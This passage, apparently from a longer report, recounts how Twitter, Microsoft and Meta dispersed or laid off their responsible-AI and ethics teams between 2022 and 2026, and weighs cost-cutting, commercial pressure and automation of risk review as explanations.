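In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. In a separate analysis of American news, ranking favoured right-leaning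 outlets only slightly, and the pattern depended on whose ratings of media bias the researchers used.

When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians individually, party made no significant difference. This can be consistent with their party-level result because audiences overlap. If ranking shows two politicians to the same users, the second adds much less to their party's reach than one with a separate audience would.

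The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the experiment. Users in the control group still saw posts that others had shared because of ranking, so the comparison probably understates the effect. The experiment also did not show what caused the effect. Platformer suggested that right-wing politicians might write posts that draw more comments, which the system then rewards. In that case it would be unclear what Twitter should change. Chowdhury said nobody wanted the company in the business of "social engineering of people's voices", though she also wanted to prevent unfair political bias. The ranking system was also far harder to remove than a cropping algorithm, because the whole product depended on it.

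Platformer praised Twitter for publishing the study but warned in the same article that such teams are fragile. Leaders may hire for them enthusiastically and later let them shrink through budget cuts or eliminate them in a reorganisation.

### The layoffs of November 2022

The disruption began before Musk owned the company. The Verge, in an article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council (2022), described a "downward spiral" in another of Twitter's research groups. The company had fired the group's boss, Dantley Davis, on the last day of a team-building trip. The turmoil reached a crisis point in April 2022, when Musk signed the deal to buy Twitter.

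META's staff expected things to get worse and hurried to publish what they could. Syme, in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*, relays Wired's interviews with six former employees, one of whom said, "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed." Three weeks before the takeover, META released a paper on bias in moderation through an open-access service, without waiting for peer review. Several more papers on misinformation and algorithms followed.

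Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. On the evening of 3 November, Twitter emailed its roughly 7,500 employees to say that layoffs were coming and that they should stay home the next day. Chowdhury posted a screenshot that evening that appeared to show her locked out of her work email. About half the staff lost their jobs.

Twitter laid off all but one member of META, and the remaining employee quit before the end of November, according to later reporting by Wired. Kristian Lum, a member of the team, also wrote that the layoff took "the entire META team minus one". But Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, wrote that "the team is gone", and VentureBeat reported that Twitter had let the entire team go.

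Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen META members who said they had lost their jobs, so the team had at least about seven people, including the one who stayed. Neither Gizmodo nor VentureBeat gave a full headcount, and Twitter did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the team. The team's size matters when estimating whether chance could explain the loss, because a layoff of half a company is more likely to remove nearly all of a small team than nearly all of a large one.

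Volker Türk, the United Nations human-rights chief, wrote to Musk after the cuts to META and to Twitter's human-rights staff, and Amnesty International USA (2022) said it was "incredibly concerned". Twitter's head of trust and safety said the company would rely more on AI to find harmful content, though it no longer had the team that had studied bias in its moderation.

### Cost-cutting or hostility

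Musk gave a financial reason for the layoffs, tweeting that there was "no choice when the company is losing over $4M/day", as The Quint reported. His $44 billion purchase of Twitter had also left the company with about $13 billion of debt. According to press reports collected by Gizmodo, he had considered laying off as many as 75% of the staff and wanted to save up to $1 billion a year on infrastructure. An owner under that pressure might well cut a team that earned no revenue, whatever he thought of its findings.

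Chowdhury believed that politics played a part. She told Wired, in remarks reproduced by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that many people mistook the work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat she was not surprised that the team was cut first, given how the new leadership had talked about ethics. Chowdhury had just lost her job, and Gandhi was an outside observer. Neither reported that Musk had ordered META's removal because of its politics.

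Twitter's managers chose which teams to cut most heavily. The size of the cuts in each department is better evidence of this than either side's statements, because an even cut would have taken half of every department. Twitter laid off its whole human-rights team, according to its former counsel Shannon Raj Singh, and nearly all of META, but only 15% of trust and safety, according to CNBC figures cited in AlterNet's *Fact-checking on social media becoming a thing of the past*.

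That choice is not clear evidence of a political motive. Trust and safety staff decide which posts and accounts to remove, which is more openly political than auditing a cropping model, and most of them kept their jobs. Twitter also needed their work every day to keep advertisers and comply with the law, whereas META's audits could stop without any user noticing that week. The cuts are consistent with an owner who kept what the site needed to run and had little regard for the rest. Hostility may have contributed, but the departmental figures are not enough to distinguish it from indifference. The new management had owned the company for about a week and can hardly have studied META's work in detail.

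Later cuts make it less likely that Twitter singled out META, but they also make the financial emergency a less complete explanation. *More Twitter workers were just laid off, including half the policy team* (Robison, 2022) reported that Twitter cut about 30 more people on 21 December, half of them from global policy, while Musk was saying that the company was on track to break even in 2023. Syme put the workforce at 2,300 some months after the takeover, down about two-thirds.

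Musk removed the top executives and dissolved the board in his first days, so META also lost the people who had approved its audits and allowed it to publish them. Chowdhury had told Tech Brew in 2021 that if leaders are dedicated to responsible AI, "they will find the money", and the team was cut once it no longer had such leaders.

### Algorithmic transparency after META

Musk had argued that Twitter's algorithm should be more transparent, and Futurism's *Shooting Feet* pointed out that META had been working on that until he fired its staff. Deitchman described her colleagues as the team that had been "pushing for algorithmic transparency and algorithmic choice". The contradiction is partly due to different meanings of transparency, since Musk mostly spoke of publishing the code, while META measured how the code affected people.

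Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, but not the training data or the model weights, the learned numbers used to score a post for a given user. A reader of the code could see, for example, that the system gave posts higher scores when it predicted replies, but could not calculate which politicians gained from this.

After Twitter cut the team, outside researchers tried to do the kind of work it had done. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measured amplification as the number of an author's tweets in participants' ranked timelines minus the number in their chronological ones. Musk's account scored far higher than any other. During the study period, Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied. The researchers thought their data pointed to unusually high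 amplification, but a popular account that posts often can score highly on this measure without special treatment. The result is therefore consistent with Platformer's allegation but does not prove it.

Twitter, which Musk renamed X in July 2023, also made outside research harder. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. One of the three breaches was failing to give researchers the access to public data that the law requires.

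In January 2026 X published code for a newer ranking system, built around a model derived from Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Musk promised to update the release every four weeks. The new system relies much more on what the model has learned and less on rules written by engineers, so readers can learn less from the code alone about why a post ranks where it does. To repeat the 2021 study of the political left and right, researchers would need a large random group of users whom X had kept off the ranked timeline, and only X can create one.

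## Microsoft: the ethics and society team, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team to other parts of the company in October 2022, then laid off the seven or so remaining members in March 2023. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, published that March, is the fullest account. It draws on interviews with employees and a recording of the meeting where an executive explained the transfers to the staff.

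### Turning principles into product design

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018, among them fairness, inclusiveness and transparency. The next year it set up an Office of Responsible AI to turn them into company rules. Designers and engineers still had to work out what a rule meant for the feature they were working on. A former member of the ethics and society team told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them how, and to write rules for areas that had none.

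The team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One of its products was Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helps designers imagine and discuss the harms an AI feature could do during its development. In the invented payments company, a designer might play an honest customer whose account the fraud classifier has locked the day before her rent is due. A fairness audit would show how often this happens, while the game might prompt the designers to ask what the customer sees on her screen and how quickly she can appeal. The team put the game online as part of a larger "responsible innovation toolkit".

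Outsiders regarded Microsoft as a model at the time. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), a case study of the company's tools and processes, was the first in a series meant to help other organisations. Santa Clara University, whose Markkula Center for Applied Ethics worked on the study, said it addressed an "intention-action gap" between wanting to act ethically and doing so. The ethics and society team worked on the same problem within Microsoft.

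### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team turned to the risks of building OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. It wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions.

The team had tested the tool with prompts that gave only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, and found the results "almost impossible to differentiate" from the artist's own work. Anyone could therefore copy an artist's style in seconds, which threatened the artist's income.

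The memo also questioned a change OpenAI had made to its terms that year, which gave users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to suggest that someone who had typed a prompt fully owned what was in effect a replica of another person's work. It added that few artists had probably agreed to let developers train models on their pictures, and that many did not know what the technology could do with them.

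Although the harm fell mainly on artists, the team presented it largely as a risk to Microsoft's brand. It warned that artists' complaints and bad publicity were likely enough that the company should act before they did damage.

The team proposed several remedies, two of which Platformer describes. The first was to block prompts that named living artists. This would have directly addressed the prompts the team had tested, although a user might still have got similar images by describing an artist's style. The second was to create a marketplace, so that a search for an artist's name would bring up work the artist had for sale. Blocking names needs little more than a list and a filter, but a marketplace is a new business with contracts and payments, and would have been hard to set up quickly.

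Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither measure and launched the tool in a handful of test countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo had prompted further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts may be accurate, since Microsoft could have made changes other than these two. But Platformer's summary of the reply does not specify the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would have helped artists.

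Later events supported part of the memo. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes another image generator, and accused it of improperly using more than 12 million images for training. The suit involved the same question of consent, although it did not depend on whether users could imitate a living artist. Microsoft began consulting news publishers and other creators in early 2023, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). It then gave web publishers more control over how it accessed and used their content.

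Employees had also warned Microsoft about the chatbot it was planning. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes several documents that ethicists and other employees wrote in about May 2022. They feared that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade people's critical thinking. Microsoft released the chatbot in its Bing search engine the following February. It is unclear whether these ethicists belonged to the ethics and society team, but they wrote several months before the company cut that team, so a lack of warnings does not explain the decision to release the chatbot.

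### The October 2022 reorganisation

The reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice-president of AI, told the team in a meeting that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models and their successors to customers very quickly. He said that much of the team would move to other areas because of that pressure.

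One employee accepted that there were "business issues at play" but asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always been concerned with the significant harm the company did to society. Montgomery replied that he did not think he would, because the pressures remained the same. He added that the staff did not have the view of the situation that he had, and could probably be thankful for it.

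In answer to questions, he told them that Microsoft would not eliminate the team: "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." He said more of the effort would go into the product teams building the services, and the "central hub" would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities.

A reasonable argument for this policy is that embedded staff are closer to the product. But in the passages Platformer published, Montgomery attributed the cut to the team to Nadella and Scott's demand for speed, and he did not claim that the central team had been working badly. The passages also do not show that Nadella or Scott asked for the reorganisation.

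Much of the urgency was commercial. By March 2023 Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Members of the team said they generally tried to support product development, but they thought the company's leaders lost interest in long-term thinking once they wanted to ship AI tools faster than rivals.

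In this first step, most of the members moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Platformer does not give the team's size just before the move, so it is unclear how many of the 30 people on the team in 2020 moved in October and how many had already left. Those who stayed said the team's reduced size made their plans difficult to carry out.

### The layoff of March 2023

On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, the remaining members were told to join a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery. On the call they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

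Microsoft had announced in January that it would cut about 10,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its workforce, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team while going all out on ChatGPT*. The seven people laid off from the ethics and society team made up less than 0.1% of those cuts. Laying off seven people saves very little for a company of that size, but a large layoff makes managers in every department look for posts they can do without. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wrote that "arguably redundant roles" were an obvious target at such a time. He also thought it was easy to see the decision as a way to remove friction during a race with competitors.

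The reorganisation made the layoff easier. Once Microsoft had moved most of the specialists into product groups, it could regard those left on the central team as duplicating their work, and too few were left to show what a central team could achieve. Montgomery may not have been planning the layoff in October. His assurance may have been sincere, and the company-wide cuts may have changed the plan afterwards.

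One employee said the loss left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products, and that Microsoft had exposed both the business and human beings to risk. Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had embedded ethical principles across the organisation when she visited several years earlier. She thought this arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without a team at the centre. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta, Amazon and Google had also shrunk their responsible-AI teams in recent months.

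### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft defended the closure by telling Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. A spokesperson told Meyer that this investment had "at times" meant changing team structures to make them more effective.

Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gave a fuller answer in a blog post of 1 May 2023, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved members of ethics and society into user-research and design teams that needed their expertise. It then made what she called "the hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven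 people.

Her reason was that no single team or discipline could get a whole company to follow its AI principles. Microsoft had therefore copied the way it already handled privacy, security and accessibility. Each main business group had a senior leader for responsible AI, supported by a network of "champions", employees who promote the company's rules among their colleagues.

Crampton attributed the change to experience of what works, whereas Montgomery had attributed it to pressure for speed. Montgomery's account is better evidence of why the change happened in October 2022, because he was speaking privately to the people affected, before anyone outside had criticised the decision. Crampton's account helps to explain why Microsoft chose to distribute the work. The company had started its champions programme in 2020, well before the rush to release OpenAI's models, so distributing the work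 was more than an excuse invented afterwards.

Kevin Scott was one of the two executives whose pressure Montgomery described. He also leads the Responsible AI Council with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the council oversees the programme. An executive in his position can delay a product until a safety problem is fixed, but he is also responsible for the technology strategy that the delay would hold up.

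The Office of Responsible AI is still running. Its Sensitive Uses programme requires employees to submit systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). In the same twelve months, Microsoft's experts reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release.

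The office's position in the company probably helped it survive. Crampton reports to Smith, while the ethics and society team belonged to the AI organisation, where Montgomery was under orders to move quickly. The office also sets rules and reviews that other departments must follow, so closing it would have left Microsoft without a way to enforce its standard. The two groups worked from the same principles, so a harm-reduction definition of safety cannot by itself explain why Microsoft kept one and closed the other.

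Microsoft has since rebuilt part of what the team did. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a process in which the Office of Responsible AI drafts a policy while a responsible-AI engineering team prepares tools and technical instructions for it. By 2026 employees could answer a few factual questions about a product, and software would direct them to the requirements that applied, which addressed the earlier problem of designers not knowing how the principles applied to them.

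A questionnaire works best for risks that somebody has already foreseen. The ethics and society team had also written rules for areas that had none. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI started a programme that gives early guidance on new capabilities, such as chatbots that remember their users and agents that operate a computer, so this work continued in some form. It is less clear whether anyone now has the job of working with designers to ask, as the team did with the image generator, who outside the company might lose out because of the product.

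### What the headcounts include

In her May 2023 post, Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. For the rest, it was "a core part of their jobs". A year later, the company's first annual transparency report put the total at over 400, more than half of them full time. The total had grown by 16.6% in the second half of 2023.

These figures imply that the number of full-time staff grew by more than 70 in 2023, although the total grew by only about 60. Microsoft must have moved some part-time members to full-time work, replaced them with full-time staff, or changed how it counted. The first explanation fits Crampton's promise to assign more people to responsible AI full time. If it is right, the company strengthened the programme by more than the rise in the total suggests.

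The total includes people in research, policy, engineering and sales, and Microsoft does not say how much of a person's job must involve responsible AI to count as a "core part". The 2024 report attributes the growth to more champions in engineering groups and more full-time staff for central infrastructure, red teaming and checks on whether products were ready to launch. By then Microsoft had more than 140 champions, over 50 of whom had joined in 2023. These additions are useful, but none obviously replaces philosophers and designers who work with a product team on what to build, so the total could rise even if Microsoft lost that expertise.

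A headcount like this also hides the movement of staff to other teams. If Microsoft counts the former ethics and society members who now work in user research and design, their move in October 2022 did not reduce the total, even if they now spend less time on ethics. Crampton also gave no figures for 2020 or 2022. She wrote that the number had grown since 2017, which doesn't show whether it rose or fell while the team was shrinking.

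In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticised Microsoft's figures. Allowing for part-timers, it estimated that Microsoft had the equivalent of 300 full-time staff working on responsible AI, at most about 4% of the 7,133 AI employees that an outside count gave for the company in March 2023. The estimate is rough, because it combines figures from different dates and relies on a guess about how much time the part-timers spend on this work, but Microsoft did not publish a comparison of its own.

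The group also objected that some of the work, such as a study of when programmers find code suggestions helpful, sounded more like market research than safety. This is a fair criticism of how broadly Microsoft defines responsible-AI work. The group's criticism of the responsible-AI team for helping natural scientists make discoveries is weaker. In Microsoft's report, this is a goal of a programme that gives outside academics access to AI models, not one of the team's listed duties.

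The governance chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports describe who does the work but give no new total. According to the 2025 chapter, the "Responsible AI community" includes the Office of Responsible AI, the champions and their managers, the engineering team, researchers and the AI Red Team. The 2026 chapter reports that Microsoft has "deepened" its investment in staff who build custom AI systems for customers. These staff submitted about 30% of the year's Sensitive Uses cases, so at least some of the recent growth follows the company's sales.

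The later reports give more figures for the work itself, such as the AI Red Team's 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. These figures show that the programme is active, and they are harder to inflate than a headcount that includes part-timers. But they do not show how often a review changed a product, since a review counts the same whether it stopped a launch or led to nothing. The memo on Bing Image Creator would have counted as one review, whatever Microsoft did with its recommendations.

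## Meta: from a responsible-AI team to automated risk review

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, broke up two teams that looked for harms in its products: Responsible Innovation in 2022 and Responsible AI in 2023. Most of their members moved to other jobs in the company. In 2025 Meta began automating the reviews that new features had to pass before launch, and it later laid off more than 100 people from the department that ran them.

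### The end of Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). The team had about two dozen members and no connection with the Google team of the same name. It advised on new products and updates of every kind, not only AI, and consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about them. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* adds that the team included engineers and people with backgrounds in civil rights and ethics.

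The team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by PC Gamer. A fairness audit might have missed this problem, because a race filter could work without errors and still help users exclude whole groups.

In September 2022 the Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. The company said most members would move to other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job, so it mainly dispersed the team and may have laid off a few people. Meta said it remained committed to the team's goals. It preferred separate teams for specific issues to one team for all of them, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*.

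Specialists in one issue, such as child safety, will usually understand it better than a general ethics team. But Responsible Innovation was supposed to notice harms that product teams had not thought of, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a harm that falls outside the specialists' issues.

Meta was under financial pressure when it closed the team. In July it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value since January, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had said that teams would shrink. The company also cut technical groups that year, including its Probability team. But moving most of two dozen people to other posts saves little, so cost alone is a weak explanation for closing this team. The team had also lost its leader, Zvika Krieger, earlier in the year, so it may have had nobody senior to argue for it.

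### The Responsible AI team moves to generative AI

Meta's Responsible AI team is a more typical example. It began in 2020 with 30 people and grew to nearly 40, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Its work included more than 20 "system cards", public explanations of how Facebook and Instagram use AI to recommend posts. Some insiders thought the cards had taken too long.

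In summer 2022 Meta reorganised all its AI staff and placed Responsible AI under a team called Social Impact. The newsletter article *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* compares this with earlier reorganisations at Microsoft and Google, which had also moved AI teams closer to their product groups. Because Meta moved many teams that summer, the move alone is little evidence of what executives thought of Responsible AI's work.

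The team then shrank to about 25. The Daily Upside, which also cites Business Insider, reported that the team's headcount had halved by October 2023. A fall from nearly 40 to 25 is a little over a third, so the two accounts may use different starting points. Layoffs earlier that year caused at least part of the loss, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

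The team's role had also narrowed. One insider told Business Insider that the work had become about how "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI group until 2022, said this shift to compliance began that year and that he found it reasonable, though not everyone on the team welcomed it.

A team that can cite a legal duty has a stronger argument than one that relies on persuasion, because a product manager cannot easily ignore the duty. But a team that checks only whether a product is legal has no reason to raise a gap like the one between the two groups of customers in the invented payments company, unless a law limits such gaps.

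In November 2023 Meta split up what remained of its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative-AI group, which was building the company's chatbots and image generators, and the rest joined the AI infrastructure unit. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* attributes this to The Information, which had seen the internal post announcing it. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs" and that the staff would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* reports that Meta told Reuters it wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of its core products.

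Google gave almost the same reason five months later when it moved its responsible-AI teams to DeepMind, but it kept those teams together, while Meta moved its staff into two units whose main job was to build AI. ITPro wrote that the argument for embedding Meta's staff made sense "to a degree", but also repeated a description of their team after its earlier restructuring as a "shell of a team" with little autonomy. If that is accurate, the team had already lost much of its influence before Meta dispersed it.

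Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers would both gain from working closely together. He advises companies to bring them together but keep a separate layer of governance for legal and compliance risks. Meta still had such a layer in 2023, when reviewers had to approve product changes before they reached users.

### How the company used to review launches

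For years, teams of human assessors checked whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or spread misleading or toxic content. Meta called these checks privacy and integrity reviews, using "integrity" to cover problems such as violent posts and falsehoods. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the process and its replacement, based on internal documents obtained by NPR, the American public broadcaster.

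The privacy part had legal backing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has supervised Meta since a 2012 settlement over its handling of personal data. In 2019 Meta paid $5 billion for violating that settlement and accepted stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Michel Protti became the company's privacy chief for products as part of the new settlement.

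The assessors were not a responsible-AI team. Most of the features they reviewed involved questions about data or content, and probably few of them were experts in measuring bias. But a feature could not launch until they approved it, an authority that the ethics teams at Google and Microsoft mostly lacked.

### Questionnaires and instant decisions

Meta changed who held that authority before it laid off the reviewers. In February 2025, The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* cited an internal post saying that product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Privacy teams would have less power to delay a launch. In March, Protti told staff that the company was "empowering product teams". Over the next two months, Meta expanded an automated system that would eventually handle up to 90% of risk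 assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system returns an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team checks that it has met those requirements before launching.

| | Earlier process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the risks | Human assessors | In most cases an AI system, using the product team's answers |
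| When people review a project | By default | When it raises new risks or the product team wants more feedback |
| Who clears the launch | The assessors | The product team, after checking that it has met the requirements |

Automating risk review and giving product teams authority over it are separate changes, and the second probably matters more. Meta could have used AI to sort cases and draft findings while leaving the decision with its assessors. It could also have kept every human review but made the results advisory. In the process Allyn and Bond describe, the product team supplies the information, decides in many cases whether a person should look at it, and confirms its own compliance.

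Automated review could go wrong at the payments company even if everyone is honest. Suppose the product manager has to say on the form whether the fraud classifier treats some customers worse than others. She knows that it locks 2.7% of honest accounts overall and has no reason to think the rate varies much, so she answers no and gets an instant approval. The software may have applied its rules correctly, but the 6% rate for group B appears only if someone separates the results by group, which was the responsible-AI team's job.

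Krieger, who had led Responsible Innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products and not mainly on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He saw room to streamline the reviews through automation but objected to pushing it too far.

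### Meta's case for automation

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". It also said it would audit the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Automating only low-risk decisions is compatible with the 90% figure if most changes to Meta's apps are minor, as they may well be, since it updates its products constantly. Specialists who examine every small change have less time for difficult cases.

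Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, made a similar argument when she spoke to NPR. She said automated systems could reduce duplicated effort, and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, though people must still check it. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account more directly. In an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he called parts of it "unfortunate mischaracterizations". Meta said the plan was to build systems that could handle a growing number of rules, not to replace human review.

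The documents NPR saw make Meta's assurance about low-risk decisions harder to accept in full, because they show the company considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, all of which involve difficult judgements. The assurance also depends on how the system decides that a project is low-risk. If it automatically approved 900 of 1,000 projects in a month and was wrong about 1% of those, nine risky projects would reach users without human review. An audit might find them, but only after people had started using the features.

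EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, argued that AI cannot accurately assess such risks because they depend on who will use a product, in what setting, and who else it will affect. This claim is too broad, since a language model can draw on many past reviews and may spot a familiar problem sooner than a tired assessor would. The objection is stronger for new problems and those the product team did not mention on its form.

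Protti (2026) gave a fuller defence the following March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. By then the system also found relevant legal requirements, pre-filled documents and looked for problems during product development. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* quotes his claim that AI "doesn't replace human judgment — it strengthens it".

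Continuous checking partly answers Krieger's objection, because the software no longer relies only on what a team chooses to write on a form. It can also catch problems earlier in development. Judging whether it works better than the old process would require knowing how often Meta's auditors overturn an automated decision and how many harmful features each process let through.

The change varies by region. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep overseeing products and data in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content. A feature could therefore get closer scrutiny for users in Dublin than in Chicago, though it poses the same risks in both.

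### What happened to the reviewers

In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation. Most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times. In a memo to staff, Protti attributed the cuts to a move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and said the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas. People would still review high or novel risks. AI would review low-risk updates, and people would audit those decisions later.

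Radical Compliance doubted that AI explained the cuts, because the leaked parts of the memo mentioned automation but not AI. Meta had also hired heavily in the early 2020s, so it might simply have been streamlining procedures that had become disorganised. But the documents NPR had obtained five months earlier do describe decisions made by AI, which suggests AI played some part. The Week also cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down product development. Meta was much richer than when it closed Responsible Innovation. Its revenue rose from $85.9 billion in 2020 to $164.5 billion in 2024, so it was not cutting reviewers to get through a crisis.

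Nobody outside the company seems to know how many people worked on risk review before the layoffs. Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit the same week, but determining which department lost the larger share of its staff would require knowing the size of each.

Even an accurate count of layoffs would miss much of what Meta changed. It would show no losses in November 2023, because the Responsible AI staff kept jobs at Meta. It would date the loss of the reviewers to October 2025, although product teams had reportedly gained the final say over privacy risks eight months earlier. Meta changed whom people worked for in the first case and what they could decide in the second, without having to dismiss anyone. Automation goes further than dispersal. A dispersed specialist may continue her old work on another team, but once software does the review, the company may no longer need anyone in that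 role.

### Moderation in 2026

Meta next extended automation in content moderation, which is trust-and-safety work. In March 2026, it said it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police. The company said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

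Language models had already replaced about half of all human moderation requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times. The newspaper expected the company to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason for the change and said the models did the job better.

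In May Meta laid off about 8,000 people (*Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), roughly 10% of its workforce. Some moderation teams seem to have lost a far larger share of their staff. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people.

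This is an employee's description of some teams, not a headcount for the whole department. Other parts of Meta also lost much more than a tenth of their people. In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Klaric (2026) mentions cuts of 30% to 40% on some of those teams and says the company had planned to shrink many teams by 60% before Zuckerberg called off a second round of layoffs.

Meta replied to its critics that, in tests, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10% more violations. If these figures hold up outside the tests, most users are better off, and so are the moderators who no longer have to look at the worst material. Heer, a critic of Meta, accepts that human moderation also has serious problems.

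But an average can hide a loss for some users, as the overall false-positive rate did at the payments company. In an invented example, human moderators make 100 mistakes, 80 on posts in English and 20 on posts in Turkish. A new system that makes 55 in English and 32 in Turkish cuts the total by 13% but makes 60% more mistakes in Turkish. Employees told the Guardian that Meta's automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English. Meta says that it tests the systems for bias and that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Error rates for each language would show whether the systems work equally well in all of them.

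The cuts to moderation should be counted separately from the losses of the Responsible AI team, because they are not cuts to fairness research. But the two are connected. Meta is handing more decisions to models trained on the past choices of human reviewers, and the models may repeat those reviewers' mistakes. A responsible-AI team would be the one to find out whether they do, and which users are harmed.

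### The Virtue AI hires

Meta was also hiring safety specialists of a different kind in 2026. In June it recruited Virtue AI's co-founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of their team. The start-up made security tools for companies, including automated red teaming and "guardrails" that check an AI system while it runs. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) cites an internal memo that called it "foundational" to keep Meta's AI products safe as they reached billions of people and its agents became more capable.

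By early October Meta was letting the group go. Stocktwits, relaying a Semafor report, quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who blamed "clashing work styles" and said the arrangement had not worked out as planned. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that hired the group, was still focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. His explanation is too vague to show whether the group disagreed with Meta about safety or about something more ordinary, such as who set its priorities.

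## OpenAI: teams for catastrophic risk were broken up too

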